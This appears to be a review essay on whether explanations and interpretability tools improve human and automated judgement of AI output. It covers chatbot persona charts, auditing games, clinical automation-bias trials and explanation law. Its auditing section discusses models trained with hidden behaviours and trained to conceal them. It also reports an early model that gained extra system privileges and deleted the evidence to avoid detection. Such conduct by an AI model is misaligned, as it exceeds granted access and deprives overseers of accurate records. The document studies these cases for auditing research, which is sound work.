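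The chart also had no visible effect on what people did. They wrote 1.64 different prompts on average with the chart and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. So if the chart raised trust, it raised trust in chatbots that were apparently no better, and we can't tell from the study which level of trust was right. People still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

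### Why the chart study could not test calibration

Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudge the chatbots they design. All 80 participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their predictions differed significantly from the persona scores for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. For example, they expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

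But they made these predictions before seeing the chart and didn't predict again afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart made their expectations more accurate. It also compared the predictions with the persona scores, not with what the chatbots then wrote. If someone expected an honest chatbot and the honesty score was low, either the person or the score could have been wrong.

People's ratings and the persona scores may not be on the same scale. A persona score of 1 means that a system prompt scored as high as the most extreme prompts that another language model wrote for that trait. Suppose someone rates their chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy, which converts to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its persona score is 0.5. The study counts this as an overestimate, although both numbers may indicate a very empathetic chatbot. The correlations between ratings and scores don't depend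 on the scales matching, and they were positive for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so people evidently had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

The scores themselves contain errors. Karny and colleagues checked them by having a language model write prompts with instructions to show each trait at one of five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up), probably the most important trait for deciding what to believe. Short prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user who adds a harmless sentence might see every bar shrink.

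One participant asked for truthfulness, noticed that the chart gave it little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. This is how a useful warning would work, but it is a single anecdote.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

An earlier display seems to have both raised and lowered users' trust. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows what the chatbot has inferred about the user. Linear probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Users can also set an attribute themselves, such as changing gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

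Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on party clothes, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, TalkTuner's panel showed the correct age, gender and education 78% of the time. Accuracy averaged over all turns was higher for men (70%) than for women (59%).

Even when the panel describes the user incorrectly, it can accurately show what the chatbot assumes about them. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Without the panel, he would have seen the odd suggestions but not the reason for them. The same man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, then set his socioeconomic status to low on the panel, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days.

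Ten participants linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot had understood them. Trust often fell when people found stereotyping, as when a woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. A display that merely impressed people would probably not have lowered their trust. The controls may largely explain this drop in trust, because they let users run small experiments on the chatbot, and nearly half of the participants noticed biased responses.

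However, this evidence comes from 19 people describing their own trust. Nobody scored the advice, so we don't know whether people trusted good advice more than bad. They adjusted their trust according to whether the chatbot had their personal details right, but a chatbot can get someone's age right and still suggest an exercise plan that would injure them.

### Picking the better of two models

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, came closer to measuring judgement. Their method, CD-T, splits an activation into a part β, which comes from the words or components under study, and a part γ, which comes from everything else. It then carries both parts through the network. At a step that sets negative numbers to zero (called ReLU), the share of the output that belongs to β is

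$$\beta_{\text{out}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{ReLU}(\beta) + \text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\gamma)\right]$$

The formula assigns β the average of what it would produce alone and what it adds when γ is already present. If β is 3 and γ is −1, the output is 2, of which the formula assigns 2.5 to β and −0.5 to γ.

CD-T can trace attention heads, but the people in the experiment saw only how much words and phrases had contributed to a prediction. These eleven graduate students, who had a research background in machine learning, compared CD-T with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, three older methods that also score the words in a text.

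In the first task, the students had to identify the more accurate of two models. Hsu and colleagues made the less accurate models by copying a film-review classifier and a news-topic classifier and shuffling 5% or 10% of each copy's weights. This cut accuracy from 92.4% to 60.9% on the reviews and from 95.1% to 66.7% on the news. The students saw explanations from both versions for texts that only one version had classified correctly. They did better with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, with which their accuracy was close to chance. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD-T on reviews and better on news.

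Each student made three comparisons per method and dataset, so each result comes from 33 judgements and has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The study also had no condition without an explanation. A model with scrambled weights may highlight obviously irrelevant words, which would make it easier to spot than a working model that has made an ordinary mistake.

In the second task, the students ranked four explanations of the same prediction by how much each led them to trust the model. CD-T got an average rank of 2.1, where 1 is the best and 2.5 is the middle. But Hsu and colleagues used only correct predictions, so a method that made people trust every prediction, right or wrong, would have ranked first.

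### Do these tools help auditors?

Auditors usually want to know whether a model has some hidden property, and they can spend much longer on the question than a user can spend on one answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams audit it. In tests of this kind, called auditing games, the researchers know the right answer because they created the problem themselves. In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues count this exercise among those in which tools that read activations clearly helped.

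Later games often use a language model as the auditor. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that have hidden behaviours, along with an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools. The investigator did best with black-box tools, which only send prompts and read the replies. The most effective of these had other models write a wide range of prompts for the model under study. White-box tools, which look inside the model, could also help.

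Some tools that did well when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap. This is the clearest evidence so far that an explanation can do well in its own tests and still not improve its reader's judgement, although the reader here was a machine.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training not to admit the behaviour made audits harder. Since all 56 models have an implanted behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

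The games that tested activation verbalisers have a similar limit. When Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, they knew what kind of secret each model had, so they could ask the oracle for it directly. They wrote two versions of each question, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and counted correct answers. Nobody had to decide whether to believe the oracle, and an auditor who accepted all its answers in the Taboo game would have been wrong most of the time.

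In real audits, there is no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Bazzani and Mossing mention two such audits in which researchers used NLAs. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own reply mentioned. In the other case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A log can confirm that the model deleted something, but the motive that the NLA added is much harder to check.

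Auditors also have to decide how much text each description should cover. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths, so that fewer descriptions could cover a long transcript. Wider windows made a Taboo model's secret word harder to find, because the descriptions mentioned it mostly at the start of a reply. Fabricated information became easier to find as the window widened, until the window was wider than the fabricated passage. So the best width depends on the problem, which an auditor may not know in advance.

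### Predicting what an edit will do

Implanted secrets may be unusually easy to find, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested the tools on natural behaviour, using the odd replies they had collected from Gemma-3-27B, mostly from real conversations. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 had tried roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new replies per edit. The researchers turned the results into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. For example, the claim about renaming the inputs of the randomNum function was true.

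The final set had 1,294 claims, about half of them true. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, up to five times per claim.

None of the tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues scored the estimates on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and varied how often Opus could use a tool and how much of the tool's output it received. Across all settings, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar when the target model was Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings for each tool also failed.

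The tools' output improved some of Opus's estimates, for instance by revealing an association that Gemma had memorised. In other cases it misled Opus or left out the relevant information, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditing games turn out differently because a model with an implanted secret has concepts in its activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for them. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. Anyone reading the randomNum conversation can see both the misleading names and the wrong range. They need to know that the names caused the wrong range, but the tools' output almost never includes this.

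The experiment did not allow steering or activation patching, because these would come close to running the edit and looking up the answer. Real auditors can use both methods and can also edit the prompt, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost only $1–2 in model fees. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases, but the evidence is indirect.

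Another defence of the tools is that they needn't be reliable, because they suggest explanations for auditors to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which NLAs had suggested explanations, including the replies in Russian and the ignored calculator result. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contained hints. Even so, plausible explanations seem easy to generate from a description of the behaviour, and an auditor with five of them still has to find out which is right.

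### Users and auditors

| | Lay user | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question | Should I accept this answer? | Does this model have a hidden problem? |
| Ways to follow up a lead | Few, apart from asking again or looking it up | Editing prompts, intervening on activations, searching training data |
| Usual cost of a false lead | A wrong decision | Time spent checking it |
| What the studies measured | Mostly reported trust | Mostly whether the auditor found an implanted behaviour |

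A tool that is often wrong can therefore be useful to an auditor but harmful to a user. An auditor who follows up ten leads and confirms one has learned something, while a user who sees one of those leads next to an answer will probably believe it. TalkTuner reduces this difference a little by letting users test what they see.

Results from automated auditors may not apply to people either. Opus 4.8 can read a long transcript closely, so it already learns a lot from the transcript alone. A person who can't follow 50 lines of code gets less from the transcript and might gain more from a description of the activations. But that person would also be worse at noticing when the description is wrong.

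### The missing experiment

A simple experiment would answer this question. People would see a model's answers to questions they mostly can't answer themselves, and decide whether to accept each one. Half the answers would be wrong. Participants would earn money for good decisions, and every group would get the same information about the model's accuracy. The main outcome would be discrimination, meaning how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment would also record reported trust and time per answer, mainly to see whether trust rises when discrimination doesn't.

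Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | Shown with each answer |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Confidence | The model's confidence as a percentage |
| Placebo | A chart of readings from the activations behind a different answer |
| Real chart | The same kind of chart, with readings from the activations behind this answer |

The chart would have a fixed format, such as bars showing how active the model's features for familiar people and facts were, so the placebo would look genuine but contain no information about whether the answer is right. If both charts have the same effect, people are responding to the presence of a chart rather than to what it shows.

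The group shown the real chart should also have to outperform the answer-only group, because a placebo can do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 60 people by Nourani and colleagues, in which meaningless explanations made it harder to perceive how well an AI system performed. A chart could therefore do better than the placebo and still be no better than showing no chart. Comparison with the confidence group shows whether a single number would help people as much as the chart does.

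Swapping explanations between questions won't work for written descriptions, because readers would notice a note about Korean history next to a chemistry problem. A better control is text in the same style, written by a language model that has seen only the question and the answer. That text might contain real clues, so this control would test whether activations add anything to what a model can infer from the question and answer alone.

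Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should train a program to predict from the readings whether an answer is correct. If it scores A on the scale where 0.5 is chance, and the readings for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best discrimination possible from the readings alone is

$$D_{\max} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.70 allows 29 points and a score of 0.85 allows 54. A gain of 10 points is therefore a realistic target if the readings are about as informative as the confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed. If the program does no better than chance, there is no point in showing the chart to people.

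The number of participants depends on how much discrimination scores vary from person to person:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{r(1-r) + w(1-w)}{k} + \tau^2 \qquad n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

r and w are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and k is how many answers of each kind a person judges. τ is how much people truly differ in discrimination, δ is the gain to detect, and n is the number of people per group. 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real gain. With a 90% chance for each comparison, the real chart has at least an 80% chance of beating both the placebo and the answer alone.

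Suppose people accept 70% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones without help, and τ is 15 points. This value of τ is a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study. If each person judges 20 answers, σ² is about 0.068, and detecting a 10-point gain requires 144 people per group.

| Answers judged per person | People per group for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|
| 8 | 288 |
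| 20 | 144 |
| 40 | 96 |

Palod and colleagues had groups of 25 people, who each judged eight answers. On the same assumptions, a study of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 34 points or more.

The calculation does not account for the possibility that a chart may help with some questions and not others. If everyone saw the same 20 answers, the result might not hold for other answers. It would be safer to draw each person's answers at random from a pool of about 400 and recruit 200 people per group, or 800 in total. That is roughly half as many as Bansal and colleagues recruited for their study of reviews and law school questions.

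The same design would work for human auditors if half of the models had a hidden behaviour and half had none. The outcome would be the percentage of models with a hidden behaviour that auditors flag, minus the percentage of models without one that they flag. With eight models per auditor, detecting a 10-point gain would again take 288 people per group, which is probably more trained auditors than anyone could recruit. A study designed to detect a 30-point gain would need 32 per group.

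## What changes when a wrong answer is costly?

In most experiments so far, accepting a wrong answer cost a participant a few cents at most, whereas in a hospital it can lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors therefore have more reason than paid volunteers to check an explanation. They also have more knowledge to check it with, so explanations might work better for them.

Medicine has the best evidence on this question. Of the experiments described earlier, the closest to law used law school questions and the closest to credit used census incomes. Neither was designed to test lawyers or lenders.

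### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

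| Help given | Accuracy | Change from no AI (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (range −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

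According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see this sign of the fault and still did much worse than without AI. One possible reason is that highlighting shows which part of an image a model used but not what it detected there, so a doctor who sees a highlighted rib may assume that the model was using the lung behind it.

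A smaller study of brain scans also found little benefit from this kind of explanation. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

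### Does experience protect people?

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't protect them enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced.

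Doubting an AI may not stop people from acting on its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of how reliable they considered the AI.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. They asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject recommendations from a language model on 21 invented cases. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They accepted 83.5% of the correct ones. (The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance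 rates may be slightly higher.)

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Training might help doctors notice when a language model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models critically. Each doctor worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations on three of the six cases.

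NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the harm came only from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about twice that difference. Without an untrained group, the trial can't rule out that the course helped somewhat, but the course clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from flawed recommendations.

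*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a follow-up trial that tested a warning about the model's accuracy. In the trial, 72 trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who did not see this information, with a range from 1.4 to 13.9.

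The warning showed doctors how likely ChatGPT's recommended diagnosis was to be right, but not why ChatGPT had recommended it. The warning may work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably detect an error that researchers planted more easily than a mistake that all the models tend to make.

### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

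The group shown step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above radiologists working alone and 7.2 points above the group shown only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. But GPT-4 itself was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and the adherence figures suggest that this matters a lot.

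| Shown to radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover correct diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations. On these cases, radiologists told correct diagnoses from wrong ones almost equally well with the full reasoning and with the diagnosis alone, so some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. These findings all remain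 uncertain, partly because the figures for wrong diagnoses come from at most seven patients per format.

The radiologists didn't seem to notice bad reasoning when the conclusion was right. They followed 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with flawed step-by-step explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations made physicians agree more with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

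The list of five options did worst at preventing overreliance, even though two-sided arguments had made people more cautious about exam answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

### Citations that look supportive

Links to sources had some of the best results among lay people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when doctors read the cited text. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an answer from a system called CORA along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

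Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Their ratings of the citations were also related to CORA's accuracy. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive passage and on 65.8% of the others.

The trouble came when a wrong answer appeared to have support.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up own answer |
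|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When the citations looked supportive, physicians changed their answers at fairly similar rates whether CORA was right or wrong. The gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 26 when the citations did not look supportive. In the exam study, readers likewise judged answers least accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful.

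This doesn't show that the citations caused the mistakes. Wrong answers with apparently supportive passages may simply have been the most plausible ones, and physicians might have accepted them even without citations. Chanda and colleagues had no group without citations and found few harmful cases. They suggest that future systems should indicate whether a passage establishes the answer or only concerns the same subject. Otherwise, readers can mistake a passage about the correct disease for proof of an incorrect treatment.

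### When one mistake costs ten times as much

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but their consequences often differ. Suppose an AI tells a doctor that a mole is harmless. If the AI is wrong and the doctor accepts its advice, a cancer goes untreated, whereas rejecting correct advice leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Say the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 1.

In an invented example, an AI assesses 100 moles for a doctor and is right about 90 of them. Explanations make the doctor accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

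| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 3 | 5 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 79 | 86 |
| Cost of rejecting correct answers | 18 | 9 |
| Cost of accepting wrong answers | 30 | 50 |
| Total cost | 48 | 59 |

The doctor makes seven more good decisions overall, with nine fewer biopsies but two more missed cancers. The total cost still rises by 23% because the missed cancers outweigh the avoided biopsies.

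More generally, let A be the model's accuracy, r and w the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and C the cost of accepting a wrong answer relative to rejecting a correct one. The average cost per answer is

$$\text{cost} = A\,(1-r) + C\,(1-A)\,w$$

An explanation that raises r by Δr and w by Δw increases accuracy but does net harm when

$$(1-A)\,\Delta w \;<\; A\,\Delta r \;<\; C\,(1-A)\,\Delta w$$

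Explanations can improve discrimination and still do net harm. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues on factual questions, they improved discrimination. But at the acceptance rates from that experiment, with a model that is right 70% of the time and a cost ratio of 10, explanations would raise the cost per 100 answers from 258 to 264, even as users' accuracy rose from 53.6% to 59.9%. The same explanations would reduce the cost if the model were right more than about 81% of the time. Source links alone would reduce the cost from 258 to 223 even with the 70% model, because they lowered acceptance of wrong answers.

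These costs also change what a sensible person should do. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, accepting it is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+1}$$

For a ratio of 10, that is about 91%. An explanation that moves a doctor from 60% to 80% sure should therefore not change the decision. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment would have incurred a total cost of 3,852 at this ratio, compared with 680 if they had rejected every recommendation. (More than half of the recommendations were wrong by design, so real systems should compare better.)

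How much worse one error is than the other depends on the decision, and sometimes rejecting correct advice is the worse error. If the AI warns of a possible cancer, accepting a wrong warning leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting a correct one leaves the cancer untreated. An explanation that made doctors accept more warnings, both correct and wrong, could then do a lot of good. In Chanda and colleagues' study, both mistakes left the physician with a wrong answer, so there is little reason to weight them differently. CORA would have done net harm only if each new error mattered more than about 4.8 times as much as each error it corrected.

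### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any features that help explain its output.

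Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The trial of trained doctors suggests that awareness alone won't prevent overreliance.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses such as credit scoring, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. Many patients will therefore have no such right when a diagnostic device is wrong.

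The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. That article is in a different chapter and originally applied from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems.

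Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the "right to explanation" to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

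In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

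None of these rules, as written, requires an account of a model's features or circuits. But the US rule does require a kind of faithfulness, because the stated factors must be the ones that mattered. A plausible explanation from a language model would not satisfy it if the model had refused the loan for another reason. A lender can test the stated factors without looking inside the model, for example by changing the applicant's income and running the application again. This test can mislead when factors are redundant. If low income and a short credit history are each enough for a refusal, raising only the income will not change the decision.

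### Inside explanations or outside checks?

Some researchers think that high stakes make internal explanations necessary. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that language models are harder to use in safety-critical tasks because people have little insight into how they work internally. The best argument for this view is that tests can miss faults that appear only in cases they leave out. A model that treats signs of old age as signs of pneumonia could score well on mostly younger patients, then fail when a hospital admits older ones. Examining the model's inner workings might reveal the fault before anyone is hurt.

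Jabbour and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Their explanations revealed the model's fault, but were shown to busy clinicians looking at one patient at a time. A developer who saw low bone density highlighted on hundreds of X-rays would be more likely to recognise the pattern, and could retrain the model. This is a good reason for developers and regulators to examine a model's internals, but a weaker reason to show them to doctors. Ideally, developers and regulators would see a comprehensiveness score beside each explanation, so they know how much it might omit.

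The opposing view is that evidence about results protects people better. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown the drugs are safe and effective. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial like this at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

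Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the model but was not significant (odds ratio 0.77, range 0.55 to 1.08). Expert reviewers found no harm that they attributed to the model. These results are more useful than any attribution graph to a hospital manager deciding whether to adopt the system, even if they suggest that the benefit is probably small.

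The trial also shows the value of monitoring how people use advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious alert, and rated about 92% of its outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the reviewers judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Underreliance may have been the bigger problem, and an explanation that made staff accept more advice might have helped.

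Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Their own trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results appeared in print almost a year later, after developers had released newer models. A hospital that updates its model can't assume that the old result still holds, so it has to keep checking outcomes after the trial ends.

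Trial results are also little help to someone who wants to dispute a single decision. On current evidence, reasons that person can check are more useful to them than a description of the model's internals. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, the applicant can point out that the recorded income is wrong. But if the model relied on the applicant's postcode instead, correcting the income won't change the decision, and the applicant may never find out why.
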